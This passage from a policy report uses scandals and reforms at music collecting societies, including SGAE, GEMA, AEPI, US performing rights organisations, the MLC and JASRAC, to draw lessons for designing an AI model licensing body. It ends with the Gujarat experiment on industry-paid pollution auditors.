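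Antón Reixa, who succeeded Bautista, told the book's authors that people had registered 11,000 works in five years with arrangements that did not exist. He also wrote to members that eleven authors might have collected a combined total of more than €25 million in five years, or about €455,000 each per year. In June 2017 police searched SGAE and several regional broadcasters and arrested 18 people. SGAE replied that the investigation concerned some of its members and one former employee, and that its current board had been fighting the practice for years.

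In February 2020 Ismael Moreno, the investigating judge, extended the case to 14 broadcasters. Del Valle (2020), in *Spain*, lists the public broadcaster RTVE, the two largest private groups and eleven regional stations. Moreno thought the fraud had probably produced about €100 million between 2006 and 2011. A trial court might reject this estimate, which was made during an investigation, as the court in the earlier case rejected the prosecution's account. The evidence that payments were distorted is stronger than the evidence of crimes, because outside reviewers confirmed the distortion and SGAE's members eventually voted to change the formula.

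### A safeguard that Spain gave up

Germany's GEMA had addressed the same problem decades earlier by forbidding its members to pass any share of their royalties to the broadcasters and other users it licensed. GEMA argued that a broadcaster with a share in certain songs would play them more, and could then largely decide how much of its own fee it got back. Two private broadcasters objected that the ban restricted their business. The European Commission accepted the ban in a decision published in 1982 because it protected a legitimate interest proportionately, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Spain*, a legal commentary.

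Spanish law also required collecting societies to keep their administration free of influence from users, but SGAE tried to achieve this by bargaining with broadcasters. Under Reixa it offered discounts to Antena 3 and Telecinco. In return, music from the channels' own publishing companies could make up no more than a third of the music they broadcast, and those companies could take no more than half of an author's royalties. In 2015 the competition authority objected that the discounts were opaque, treated broadcasters unequally and interfered with the two channels' choice of music. To avoid a penalty, SGAE promised to change the system, and both the discounts and the limits ended.

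The commentary faults the authority for hardly considering why SGAE wanted the limits. That criticism is fair, but SGAE should not have made a rule against conflicts of interest through a private deal with two large customers. A general ban like GEMA's would have been easier to defend. The episode also shows that adding supervisors doesn't always add protection. The authority was responsible for competition among broadcasters, and to protect that competition it removed a limit on self-dealing that helped thousands of composers.

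### Votes that came with the royalties

SGAE's members could have changed the payment formula themselves, but the number of votes each member had depended on earnings. LeGardon and García Aristegui report that a member's "temporary" votes reflected the previous year's royalties and "permanent" votes those of the previous five years. Antonio Onetti, a former president of the society's foundation, complained to them that the night-time music was distorting the votes as well as the payments.

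An invented example shows how this could protect a small group. A society has 1,000 ordinary members who earn €2,000 a year each in royalties, and eleven who earn €100,000 each from night-time broadcasts. Each €1,000 in royalties gives a member one vote. The ordinary members have 2,000 votes and the eleven have 1,100, or 35 percent of the total. If changing the statutes requires two-thirds of the votes, the eleven can block a change, although they make up about 1 percent of the members. As long as they block it, they keep earning the royalties that give them their votes.

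Weighting votes by earnings is meant to protect the professionals whose songs bring in the money. Most members of a large society earn very little, and with equal votes they could award themselves the professionals' royalties. But weighting only works if earnings fairly measure what each member contributes, because anyone who can artificially raise their earnings also gains votes.

The best figures on SGAE's voting come from June 24, 2019, when its assembly considered new statutes. IQ Magazine reported that 1,356 of 18,000 eligible members took part. Legrand (2019), in *Deadlock at SGAE as general assembly fails to vote*, gives a total of 24,691 "voters". These must be weighted votes, since they come to about 18 per participant. The proposal received 62.8 percent but needed two-thirds. It fell short by about 950 votes, as many as about 52 average participants would have cast.

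The evidence doesn't show that the night-time earners voted to protect themselves. SGAE blamed the multinational music publishers, which were among the wheel's loudest critics, and accused them of forming a blocking minority to extract concessions. Neither explanation is supported by a record of how each member voted. Either way, the result shows that a few dozen people with many votes could decide the future of a society with 120,000 members.

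Control of the board also mattered. Reixa lost his post in July 2013, and said it was because he had attacked the wheel. *Spanish music publishers threaten to leave PRO* (Reid, 2018) reports that representatives of Warner/Chappell, Peermusic and EMI Songs lost their seats in late 2017. The stated reason, which the publishers disputed, was that they had exceeded their term limits. Term limits normally protect an organisation from entrenched insiders, but here they removed some of the board members with the most reason to object to how SGAE divided the money.

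### Expulsion, and what followed

Outside pressure had more effect, though it took years. SGAE depends on contracts with foreign societies, which collect royalties for each other's songwriters. Most of these societies belong to CISAC, the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers, which sets professional rules for its members. In April 2018 CISAC gave SGAE a report with 17 recommendations. Two months later the publishers' international trade body accused SGAE of rejecting a binding arbitration decision on television royalties and criticised CISAC for doing too little, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers warn Spanish society they'll dump it*.

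The Spanish government also issued SGAE with a formal warning in 2018, and later blocked more than €2.5 million in royalty advances. In February 2019 the culture minister asked the National Court for permission to remove the society's governing bodies and run it for an initial six months, as Panorama Audiovisual reported. By June the minister was still only threatening supervision or the loss of SGAE's licence. Requiring a judge's permission makes a ministry less likely to abuse its power to take over a private society, but it also leaves the people the ministry wants to replace in charge while it waits.

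On May 30, 2019, CISAC's assembly voted to expel SGAE for a year. CISAC (2019) cited discriminatory treatment of rightsholders and unfair distribution, and said it could lift the sanction at any time if SGAE made enough progress. In a separate account, CISAC put the majority at 90 percent and pointed to its earlier success with India's society, IPRS, which it had expelled in 2016, helped through a two-year reform and then readmitted.

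SGAE's assembly rejected the new statutes less than a month after the expulsion. This was the third failed attempt, and the board postponed the next vote from October to January 2020, by which time a number of members would have left, according to IQ Magazine's *SGAE postpones upcoming reform vote*. Meanwhile Unison, a small rival in Barcelona, won a court ruling that rightsholders could withdraw some or all of their rights from SGAE. In January the statutes passed with 85 percent of the votes. Panorama Audiovisual (2020) links the reform to changes in Spanish copyright law and to demands from the ministry and CISAC.

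Despite the vote, SGAE had not met the ministry's request to redo its 2018 distribution, Legrand (2020) notes in *SGAE members approve new statutes*. Its president, the soprano and composer Pilar Jurado, dismissed the request as concerning a past that had nothing to do with the present. The board removed Jurado that April, by 22 votes to 13. CISAC readmitted SGAE in March 2021, and about four months later the ministry closed its warning, according to SGAE's *Resumen anual*. CISAC's annual report (2021) attributes the readmission to reforms.

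SGAE's members did not approve a new model for dividing television royalties until 2022, fifteen years after Telecinco began its night-time concerts. The model divides royalties by audience, broadcasting time and spending on advertising. The proposal received 65.3 percent of the vote, according to Creative Industries News' *Spain's SGAE changes its model for the distribution of television royalties* (2022). It would have failed under the two-thirds rule, which the statutes had not met in 2019.

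SGAE's later disputes with the authorities have concerned its market power more than its payments to members. In 2024 the competition authority fined it €6.4 million for designing its tariffs so that every radio operator and nearly every television company effectively paid a flat rate (CNMC, 2024). Flat rates had also meant that a broadcaster paid nothing extra for another hour of night-time music. Another case began in 2017, when rival societies complained that SGAE made members hand over all their rights. At the end of October 2026, Santos (2026) reported in *El Supremo anula la sentencia que dejó sin sanción a la SGAE* that the Supreme Court had annulled a judgment that spared SGAE a penalty.

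### Five other ways to fail

Greece's main collecting society, AEPI, was a private company controlled by one family, not owned by songwriters. After years of complaints, the state ordered an Ernst & Young audit of its accounts for 2011 to 2014. The results, which became public in 2017, showed a deficit of roughly €20 million and tens of millions of euros in unpaid royalties. In 2018 the government appointed a temporary commissioner and then withdrew AEPI's licence. Spain's ministry had been unable to intervene in this way, but Greece did so only after the money was missing. A special unit at the state copyright office then took over collection for a time.

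In the Dutch case, the composer Melchior Rietveldt found that music he had written for an anti-piracy film was being used on commercial DVDs, and he had trouble getting his royalties from the society Buma/Stemra. One of its board members offered to help if Rietveldt signed the piece over to the board member's own music company, which would keep a third of the money. Rietveldt recorded the call, and a television programme broadcast it in December 2011. The board member denied wrongdoing and gave up his board duties. The recording is good evidence of a conflict of interest, but it does not prove a crime. The conflict could arise without anyone falsifying anything, because Buma/Stemra was slow to pay and a person with influence inside it was in a position to charge for faster payment.

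In Belgium, the makers of the comedy programme *Basta* tested whether SABAM checked what it was charging for. In early 2011 they asked for a licence for an event and submitted a list of invented artists, some named after household products. SABAM asked for the fee anyway. One test cannot show how common such bills were, but this one cost little and produced evidence that a review of SABAM's written procedures might have missed.

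A society may have a decent excuse for charging without checking every song, because checking costs money. SABAM's tariff for festivals gave a discount only when less than two-thirds of the music came from its repertoire, and a larger one below one-third. Festival organisers objected that software could now identify the songs much more exactly. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed such rough tariffs unless a more precise method would achieve the same aim without disproportionately increasing costs, so societies have less excuse for them as the technology improves.

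In 2002, SGAE applied a standard tariff to Muzikalia, a Spanish website about independent music that earned no money and had permission from the composers and labels whose songs it offered. According to LeGardon and García Aristegui, SGAE still demanded a minimum of €375 a month for each of two sections. The site closed both. Many of the artists it had featured were not SGAE members, so they would probably have received nothing from the fee.

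Regulators in Kenya and Nigeria had trouble using their main power over collecting societies, which is to withhold a licence. In 2017 the Kenya Copyright Board refused to renew the licence of the Music Copyright Society of Kenya and licensed a new society in its place. The older society fought the decision in court and later regained a licence. In 2021 the board withdrew the licences of three societies, saying they had failed to account for royalties and pay them out. It later resumed licensing societies, but by 2025 it was again warning businesses not to pay the Music Copyright Society.

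Nigeria's regulator approved a single music society, COSON, in 2010 and refused its older rival, MCSN. In 2017 the attorney general directed the regulator to approve MCSN as well. A year later the regulator suspended COSON after a struggle over its leadership, and did not renew its licence when it expired in 2019. Each side accused the other of abuse, and after years of litigation they still disagree about what happened. In both countries a hotel or radio station could pay one society in good faith and then receive a demand for payment from another.

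| Case | What outsiders could not see | Who exposed it | How long it lasted | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGAE's digital subsidiary | Alleged sham contracts; nobody proved them | Police and prosecutors | Not established | A court acquitted the defendants |
| SGAE's night-time royalties | Who owned and profited from little-heard music | Reixa, publishers, police and CISAC | From about 2006; the formula changed in 2022 | Formal warning, blocked advances, attempted takeover |
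| AEPI | A large deficit and unpaid royalties | Auditors working for the state | At least the audited years, 2011 to 2014 | Commissioner, then loss of licence |
| Buma/Stemra | A board member's private interest in a claim | The composer and a television programme | One negotiation | The member gave up his board duties |
| SABAM | That it charged without checking the artists | Television comedians | Unknown | No court ruling came from the test |
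| Kenya's societies | How much of the fees reached members | The copyright board | Repeated disputes since 2017 | Refused, withdrew and reissued licences |
| COSON | Disputed between the society and its regulator | Rival board members and the regulator | Open conflict since 2017 | Suspended the licence and let it lapse |

These cases show how misconduct happens, but not how often. CISAC had 239 member societies in 2019, and its account of the Spanish case names two that it had expelled, which is less than 1 percent. That figure far understates misconduct, because SGAE's night-time payments continued for more than a decade before CISAC acted. A list of scandals overstates it, because the list leaves out the honest societies. The cases also come from places where somebody could investigate. The same conduct might stay hidden indefinitely at a society with no rebellious president, foreign publishers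 or curious comedians to expose it.

### From royalties to approvals

AEPI kept other people's money. This would be a small risk in an AI licensing body, because it would give out approvals, places in the queue, early access to tests and influence over standards. But several of the other mechanisms don't depend on royalties.

The wheel worked because SGAE counted minutes of broadcast music, which were easy to produce, instead of measuring how many people listened, which was harder. An AI body could make the same mistake if it gave faster reviews to labs that had submitted more safety tests. A lab could then run thousands of easy tests that even a dangerous model would pass. If updates to approved models get a lighter review than new models, labs will also have a reason to describe new models as updates, much like the false arrangements. The body will need its own way to tell the difference.

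A broadcaster's right to collect royalties through its own publishing company is probably the closest parallel for AI licensing. Under the industry-funded plans, labs would pay fees to a body that would spend them on computing power, testing software and outside evaluators. If a lab owned a stake in one of those suppliers, part of its fee would come back to it, and the supplier would have a reason to please its owner. GEMA's rule could easily be adapted to forbid licensed companies from holding a stake in anyone the body pays. The rule would be harder to apply to computing power, because Google, for example, both sells it and uses it to train its own models.

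Weighted voting would carry over wherever the companies have votes. If each approved model or each dollar of fees brought more influence over the next standard, the largest labs could write tests that suited them, win more approvals and gain still more influence. A board of outsiders with equal votes, as Hassabis proposes, would prevent this. The companies could still dominate technical committees below the board, since the board would have to rely on someone's expertise.

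The Dutch case applies almost directly to an AI licensing body. If each day cut from a review were worth millions of dollars to the applicant, a board member or adviser who could speed it up would have something far more valuable to sell than help with a composer's royalties. Disclosure of interests would help. Publishing the queue would too, because an insider could not sell an applicant an earlier place without everyone seeing the change.

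A supervisor could also test the licensing body the way the Belgian comedians tested a collecting society. It could build a model with a known dangerous ability, submit it under an invented company's name and see whether the body found the problem. The body might recognise a false applicant, because few companies can build a frontier model, so the supervisor would need a real lab's help or would have to test the evaluators separately. This method is one of the few ways to catch a wrong approval before anyone gets hurt, and it does not require the public to understand the body's tests.

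Abuse would be harder to detect in most other respects. A songwriter can compare a royalty statement with what was on the radio, and SGAE's opponents included companies with the money to pursue it for years. A lab that lost its place in the queue might suspect favouritism but would have no statement to check. CISAC had leverage over SGAE because SGAE needed foreign societies to pay its members. A national AI body could work alone, so it would face similar pressure only if other countries began accepting its approvals and could stop doing so.

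## Public inquiries into transparency and the number of societies

Police and auditors usually investigate a collecting society because someone has accused it of wrongdoing. A public inquiry can also take up the far more common complaints about lawful conduct. American bars and broadcasters complain about having to pay too many societies, and little-known songwriters complain that the money goes to stars. But nearly everyone who answers an inquiry stands to gain or lose from what the government does next.

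### What Congress asked

In September 2024 three Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee wrote to the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright. Businesses had told them that new organisations were demanding royalties and threatening lawsuits. The three asked why the number of societies was growing, what this cost businesses that play music, and how accurately societies paid lesser-known writers compared with stars.

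In February 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office put ten questions to the public in *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations*. It left out antitrust because the Justice Department supervises the consent decrees. The inquiry therefore could not properly examine one likely reason the number of societies has grown, which is that the decrees bind ASCAP and BMI but none of their competitors.

The inquiry received more than 5,000 comments, of which over 4,600 were nearly identical letters from ASCAP's songwriters. More than 6,800 BMI songwriters signed one joint comment. On the other side, over 450 small businesses signed a single letter. These totals show how well each side can organise, but they are a poor guide to what most songwriters or bar owners think.

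In its reply to Congress that November, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) summarised the comments and made no new recommendations. It repeated its earlier view that licensing should be more efficient, that users need reliable data on who owns each song, and that songwriters should be able to see how societies calculate their payments. It still opposed compulsory licences, which let anyone use a work for a fee set by law, except where the market cannot work at all.

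The Office had asked only for comments, so no society had to disclose its accounts. When asked about the cost of paying additional societies, ASCAP replied that the other societies' fees were mostly confidential. Congress therefore received a thorough list of complaints without the figures it would need to judge them.

### From two societies to six

For most of the twentieth century, only two American societies mattered to most music users. A third, SESAC, dates from about 1930, but it concentrated on European music for decades and stayed small. Three more have appeared since 2013. The membership figures in the table come mainly from BMI's *Comments of Broadcast Music, Inc* (2025).

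| Society | Founded | Writers and publishers | Under a consent decree | Public list of songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAP | 1914 | More than 1 million | Yes | Songview, shared with BMI |
| SESAC | 1931 | About 15,000 | No | Its own, which users can download |
| BMI | 1939 | About 1.4 million | Yes | Songview, shared with ASCAP |
| Global Music Rights (GMR) | 2013 | Between 150 and 200 | No | Its own, available in bulk on request |
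| Pro Music Rights | 2018 | No reliable public figure | No | Searchable, but BMI doubts that some entries are real songs |
| AllTrack | 2019 | No reliable public figure | No | Searchable, but several users and rivals find it hard to use |

GMR has fewer than 200 members, but a classic rock station can hardly ignore it because it represents writers for the Eagles, Bon Jovi and Bruce Springsteen. The Radio Music License Committee and Motion Picture Association (2025), which speak for most commercial radio stations and the largest film and television companies, told the Office that their members also broadcast a great deal of music they do not choose, in advertisements, in repeats of old programmes and from the loudspeakers at football games. Ownership information for a new hit can take months to appear, and a station that guesses wrong in the meantime risks a lawsuit.

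Songs with several owners make the problem worse because, under fractional licensing, the owner of a tenth of a song can keep all of it off the air. The two groups cite research by Caoui and Galasso, who found that the average number of writers and publishers per song tripled between 1958 and 2021. Beyoncé's "Alien Superstar" credits 24 writers.

In the permits model, the societies' licences are complements, so another society adds another bill. Suppose ASCAP and BMI each charge a bar $500 a year. A new society persuades writers with 5 percent of the music to leave ASCAP and BMI, and charges the bar $100. If the older societies keep their prices, the bar pays $1,100 for the same songs it used to get for $1,000. The writers who moved share the $100, after the new society's costs and profit. Those who stayed also gain, because they divide the old fees among fewer songs. If ASCAP and BMI each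 cut their price by 5 percent instead, the bar would pay $1,050.

Users, including the American Hotel & Lodging Association in its comments to the Office, say that the older societies do not cut their prices. The National Association of Broadcasters complained that three-stop licensing had become four-stop licensing without giving stations any additional music. An entrant can even push up the older societies' fees. According to the Radio Music License Committee and Motion Picture Association, ASCAP cited the SESAC and GMR agreements as benchmarks for "materially higher fees" in its fee dispute with radio stations.

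The two groups call the added costs enormous but give no total. The concert case gives a better indication of their scale, since GMR's price there was more than twice ASCAP's after a rough adjustment for catalogue size. But the First Church of Christ, Scientist, found the growing number of societies confusing and had not yet paid more because of it.

### The societies' answer

BMI accuses the users of hypocrisy because they complained in the rate courts for years that ASCAP and BMI faced too little competition, then wanted protection from competitors when they arrived. The charge is weaker than it sounds, because users had wanted several sellers of the same songs so that they could choose the cheapest, but they got several sellers of different songs, competing for songwriters. A society attracts songwriters by promising to pay them more, and most of the extra money has to come from users.

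Societies regard higher bills as the point of competition, and argue that if a bar used to pay too little, a higher bill is a correction rather than a harm. ASCAP estimates an average bar or restaurant spends a fraction of a percent of its revenue on performance rights, and BMI says its licence often costs a bar just over a dollar a day. Both also argue that nobody has to buy every licence, because a business can play only ASCAP's songs or subscribe to a background music service that has already paid the societies. According to ASCAP, some radio and local television stations plan their music around the licences they hold.

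This works for a shop with a fixed playlist, but it's little help to a bar with a live band or a station that broadcasts other people's programmes. A 1998 law also lets many small premises play ordinary radio and television broadcasts without a licence, though it doesn't cover live music. Studies from around that time estimated that about 70 percent of restaurants and bars qualified.

Stars who can bargain with several societies have probably gained from the new entrants. The evidence about everyone else is much weaker, because no commenter compared songwriters' incomes before and after entry. Investors have also expected to gain. One private equity firm bought BMI for a reported $1.7 billion, and another took a stake in GMR in a deal reported at $3.3 billion. ASCAP is now the only American society that operates on a not-for-profit basis.

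Songwriters may bear some of the extra cost themselves. Several groups complained that venues deduct society fees from what they pay performers, many of whom are playing their own songs. ASCAP says that nobody audits these deductions.

### Lists that users cannot quite rely on

A user can avoid a society's songs only if it knows which ones they are. In 2020 ASCAP and BMI launched a joint database, Songview, which covers more than 20 million works and lists the owners' shares of each. SESAC and GMR agreed in September 2025 to add their songs. Broadcasters objected that ASCAP's terms of use disclaim responsibility for errors and that BMI's forbid users to copy the data without permission. Searching the database one title at a time is also impractical for a station with thousands of songs to check.

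The disclaimers pose less risk to users than they appear to. ASCAP's decree bars it from suing over a song missing from its list, BMI and GMR have made similar promises, and SESAC gives users 45 days to get a licence after it lists a song. But each of these limits binds only one society, so a station that relies on ASCAP's entry for a co-written song can still face a claim from the other writer's society.

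The newest societies have attracted the harshest criticism, much of it from competitors. BMI found that AllTrack advertised the singer Billy Ray Cyrus on its homepage while holding a share of one song he had performed. AllTrack replied that it never advertises rights it does not have and that its catalogue has always been searchable. In 2018 ASCAP looked into copyright registrations by Pro Music Rights and found millions of supposed works that seemed to be computer-generated sounds or random titles.

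After the U.S. Copyright Office's notice named Pro Music Rights as one of the six societies, its parent company announced that the federal government had officially recognised the society. The Office had to explain that a mention in a notice has no effect on a business's legal status. An AI auditor could mislead customers in the same way. Under Anthropic's draft bill, for example, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and one that had only filled in the form could tell customers it was government-approved.

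### Dividing money when nobody records the songs

Streaming services report every song they play, and BMI processes data on more than two trillion performances a year, but bars report almost nothing. ASCAP chooses among three methods by comparing the cost of counting with the fees. It uses a census, or complete count, where data are cheap, and a random sample where they are not. It considers even a sample too expensive for small bars, shops and gyms, so it divides their fees using performances elsewhere as a proxy.

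Samples and proxies fail in different ways. If a sample catches one play in every hundred, it will catch a hit with 100,000 plays about 1,000 times, and the estimate will usually be within a few percent of the truth. It will miss a song with 50 plays about 60 percent of the time. About 31 percent of the time, it will catch that song once and credit it with 100 plays, twice the real number. The songwriter's income then depends heavily on chance, but over many years it averages out to the right amount.

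A proxy based on radio misses the same local songwriters year after year, so its errors do not average out. Adding streaming data helps unknown writers somewhat, because streaming services report obscure songs too.

BMI maintains that its mix of radio, streaming and concert data closely matches what people hear in bars, but it offers no comparison to support this. In an unpublished study from the National Independent Venue Association, performers had written 94 percent of the songs they played in small venues. Sound Music Cities estimated from local surveys that 45 to 60 percent of local musicians belong to no society. Both figures come from groups critical of the present system, and they may describe small music clubs better than ordinary bars. Even so, they would have to be far off for radio hits to be a good proxy for what is played in small venues.

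The set lists that songwriters submit partly correct the proxy. ASCAP pays every member whose songs are on a list, not only the one who sent it. The amount depends on what the venue pays, so a single show at a small club earns very little. Richard Paul, an independent songwriter, told the Office that this system had paid him even though he had no big hits. But he complained that ASCAP did not forward his lists to BMI, so a co-writer who belonged to BMI could go unpaid for those performances. An association of talent agents and managers had heard that reporting took more effort than the payment was worth.

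ASCAP has reasonable objections to monitoring every bar. Noise interferes with song-recognition software, bars might switch the equipment off, and the cost would come out of small fees. These objections are weaker against a one-off study. Researchers could record the music in a few hundred bars for a month and compare the results with the payments writers would have received under the proxy. That would answer the three congressmen's question about little-known writers, which was still unanswered after more than 5,000 comments.

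An AI licensing body could develop a similar bias if it learned about accidents mainly from large labs with good reporting systems. Its tests would then fit how those labs' customers use the models, and it might know little about harm from a model that thousands of strangers had downloaded and altered.

### Unmatched royalties and a five-year review

Streaming is one of the few areas where money that has not reached its owners has been measured. A stream requires permission to copy a song as well as to perform it. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a single blanket licence for the right to copy and required the head of the Copyright Office to appoint one nonprofit organisation to run it. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) has run it since 2021.

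A streaming service knows which recording it has played but may not know who wrote the song. Royalties are "unmatched" if the MLC cannot connect the recording to a song. They are "unclaimed" if it identifies the song but one or more owners are missing, as BMI's *Review Your Songs Today To See if You're Eligible for Royalties* explains. Before 2021 the services kept this money. The new law protected them from certain lawsuits if they handed it over, and twenty of them transferred about $424 million, according to Music Ally's *MLC reveals $424.4m of unmatched US streaming royalties*.

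The MLC now puts that sum at $397 million. According to The MLC's *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026), it had paid out nearly $236 million, or more than 59 percent, by May 2026. That left about $161 million unpaid, although some of the uses dated back to 2008. The record is better for newer royalties. The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* reports an average match rate of 85 percent at first and 90 percent after further attempts.

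The MLC plans to divide each month's leftover money among the songs it matched for that month, in proportion to their earnings, a method that resembles the radio proxy. Suppose a service owes $100 for a month, and the MLC can match $90 of it. A hit with 2 percent of the matched royalties gets $1.80 at first and another 20 cents later. The unidentified writers who earned the other $10 get nothing. The amounts may be modest, since BMI expects less than $7 million from January 2021 to remain at the first such distribution in 2027.

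The arrangement still contains a conflict of interest. By law, publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on the MLC's board and songwriters hold four. The largest publishers collect the largest share of matched royalties, so they would also receive most of the royalties the MLC failed to match. There is no sign in its record that the MLC has stopped looking for the owners of unmatched royalties, but a safer rule would send that money where the people in charge of the search could not benefit from it.

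Streaming companies pay for the search. DIMA's *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026) puts their spending on the MLC at a quarter of a billion dollars since its creation, or about six cents for each dollar it has distributed. The MLC still sued Spotify in 2024, claiming that the company had underpaid, though a judge dismissed the original complaint the following year. The companies pay an assessment that a separate board of copyright judges approves, so they cannot simply withhold the money when they object to what the MLC does.

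The law also requires a review of the MLC's appointment every five years. Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation* (2026) reports that the first review began in January 2024 and that the decision to keep the MLC came at the end of May 2026. The review took nearly half of the five-year cycle. During it, the Artist Rights Institute, an advocacy group, and the publisher Abby North pointed to serious problems with the MLC's data and warned the Copyright Office against a perfunctory review, according to The Trichordist (2025), a campaigning blog. The next review should start in January 2029, according to The MLC (2026).

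Replacing the MLC would be difficult even if it did badly in a review. A candidate must be a nonprofit created by copyright owners and endorsed by owners who together hold the largest share of the market. The MLC says it was the only applicant that met all the criteria in 2019. A challenger would need the big publishers' support, which gives those publishers more power over the outcome than any songwriter who feels cheated. If an AI law made a licensing body's reappointment depend on the largest labs' support, the review would protect the labs' interests better than the public's.

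### Europe, Australia and Japan

The European Union has relied on disclosure. Its 2014 directive on collective rights management applies to every collecting society in the union. Songwriters may choose a society in any member state and leave with no more than six months' notice. Societies must normally pay royalties within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected them. They must also publish their standard tariffs, their distribution policies and an audited annual transparency report.

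Member states had until April 2016 to write these rules into national law. Several were late, and the European Commission took Spain to court over the delay while SGAE's night-time royalties were still distorting payments there. The Commission's 2021 assessment was broadly positive about transparency and governance, but supervision still varied a good deal between countries.

The annual reports would probably not have exposed SGAE's problem in any case. They break payments down by type of right and type of use, so a reader can see how much a society paid out for television. But they do not have to list payments for individual works, so a reader cannot tell whether the television money went to prime-time composers or to a few people whose music was broadcast at four in the morning.

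Europe has had a version of the American problem. After the Commission encouraged societies to compete for online rights in 2005, large publishers moved theirs to a few societies. A streaming service that could once get nearly everything from one national society then needed several licences. The 2014 directive tried to bring the catalogues back together. If a society already licenses another society's songs across borders, it must do the same, on request and on equal terms, for a society that does not offer cross-border licences itself.

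Australia puts the burden of proof on the collecting society. APRA AMCOS takes over its members' performing rights, which could break competition law, but the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission can authorise this for a limited period if the public benefits outweigh the harm. Every few years APRA AMCOS has to argue its case again, and its customers can object in public. The commission has used renewals to add conditions, including an outside process for resolving disputes, clearer ways for members to license their own music, and more disclosure about fees and distribution.

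Australia's music collecting society loses its legal protection unless it applies for renewal, whereas ASCAP in America can continue under its existing decree until the Justice Department persuades a court to change it. The expiry date puts only limited pressure on the Australian society, however, because refusing renewal would leave thousands of venues without a practical way to license music, and the competition commission has kept renewing the protection. If an AI licensing body's authority also had an expiry date, the law would have to specify whether any lab or no lab could release a frontier model once that authority lapsed.

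The Japanese case concerned the fee charged by JASRAC, the dominant society. Commercial broadcasters paid JASRAC 1.5 percent of their revenue, however much of its music they played. A rival called e-License began licensing broadcasters in 2006. A broadcaster with ¥10 billion in revenue owed JASRAC ¥150 million. If it played e-License's songs instead of JASRAC's, it still owed JASRAC the full amount and had to pay e-License as well. Many stations avoided its songs.

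Japan's Fair Trade Commission ordered JASRAC to change this in 2009. The commission reversed its order in 2012, and e-License then went to court. In 2015 the Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that JASRAC's fees tended to exclude competitors. The industry settled that year on a formula that reflects each society's share of the music broadcast. If a tenth of the music came from a rival society, the fee owed to JASRAC would fall from ¥150 million to ¥135 million. JASRAC dropped its challenge to the original order in 2016, ten years after e-License had entered the market. By then e-License had merged with another small society.

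The new formula addresses the American hotels' complaint that old societies charge the same after losing songs. It stops a station from paying twice for the same share of its airtime, and it lets a new society compete for that airtime. A station that wants all the music still needs every licence, because the catalogues are not interchangeable.

### Which approvals an AI lab could choose between

A lab that wants to release a model worldwide would need approval from every government that requires it, which makes the approvals complements. The lab could skip a small country, but would find it hard to skip the United States or the European Union. It can, however, release the model in one country while it waits for approval in another, whereas a radio station cannot broadcast only the half of a song it has licensed. A slow government would therefore delay its own citizens' access more than anyone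 else's.

Specialist approvals could be harder to work around. If one body had to clear a model for biological risk and another for hacking, either could block the whole release, just as the owner of a tenth of a song can block its use. Separate approvals might still be justified, since each danger needs its own experts, but the two bodies should have to review the model at the same time and meet a common deadline.

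If the law accepted a report from any accredited auditor, the auditors would be substitutes for one another. Auditors that competed for labs would pass the risk on to the public, much as collecting societies that compete for songwriters pass the cost on to music users.

Governments could also turn complementary approvals into substitutes by agreeing to accept each other's, as full-work licensing would have done for shared songs. Mutual acceptance would spare labs much repeated work, but a lab could then apply to the most lenient government and get access everywhere. Australia's licensing of venues suggests a compromise. Since 2019, venues there have been able to get the rights to songs and recordings through a single licence, although two separate organisations still represent the owners. Governments could similarly share one set of test results while each made its own decision about release.

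JASRAC's old fee would be a bad model for funding those tests. If every lab owed the licensing body a flat annual fee that covered all testing, labs would have little reason to pay an outside tester for a better test. The body should charge a lab less when it submits acceptable results from an outside tester, provided that someone other than the lab chose the tester.

Disclosure rules would have to cover individual decisions. An annual report giving only the number of approvals and the average waiting time could hide favouritism towards one lab, just as a total for television hid the night-time concerts. For each application, the body could publish the date it arrived, the tests run, who ran them, how long they took and the result, while keeping the test questions secret. It should release these records as a file that anyone can download and analyse, which Songview still does not offer its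 users.

The unmatched streaming royalties became known because services had logged every play and a law made them hand the money over. Nobody wrote down what bands played in American bars in 2015, so no law can recover that information now. Labs would likewise have to keep their test logs and accident reports from the start, including for models they never submitted for approval.

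## Experiments and statistics on inspectors paid by industry

Test logs are useful only if the people who write them report what they find, and under several of the AI plans those people would depend on the labs for their income. Laffont and Tirole's model explains why a dependent inspector might hide a bad result, and the scandals at collecting societies show that some insiders put their own interests first, but neither shows how often inspectors hide bad results. To find out, researchers have to measure the same thing twice, once through an inspector with a reason to please the company and once through somebody without one. The best study of this kind took place in factories in western India.

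### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat contains three of India's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court, hoping to make up for weak government inspections, required annual private environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who spent about a day there in each of three seasons, measured what came out of its pipes and chimneys, and sent the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

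The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

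The researchers worked with the Board to test a different system on the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of which made textiles. They picked 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit.
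3. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported airborne dust at between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit in 73 percent of these factories, but the colleges found levels in that range in only 19 percent. The colleges found 59 percent of the factories above the limit, while the auditors had reported 7 percent.

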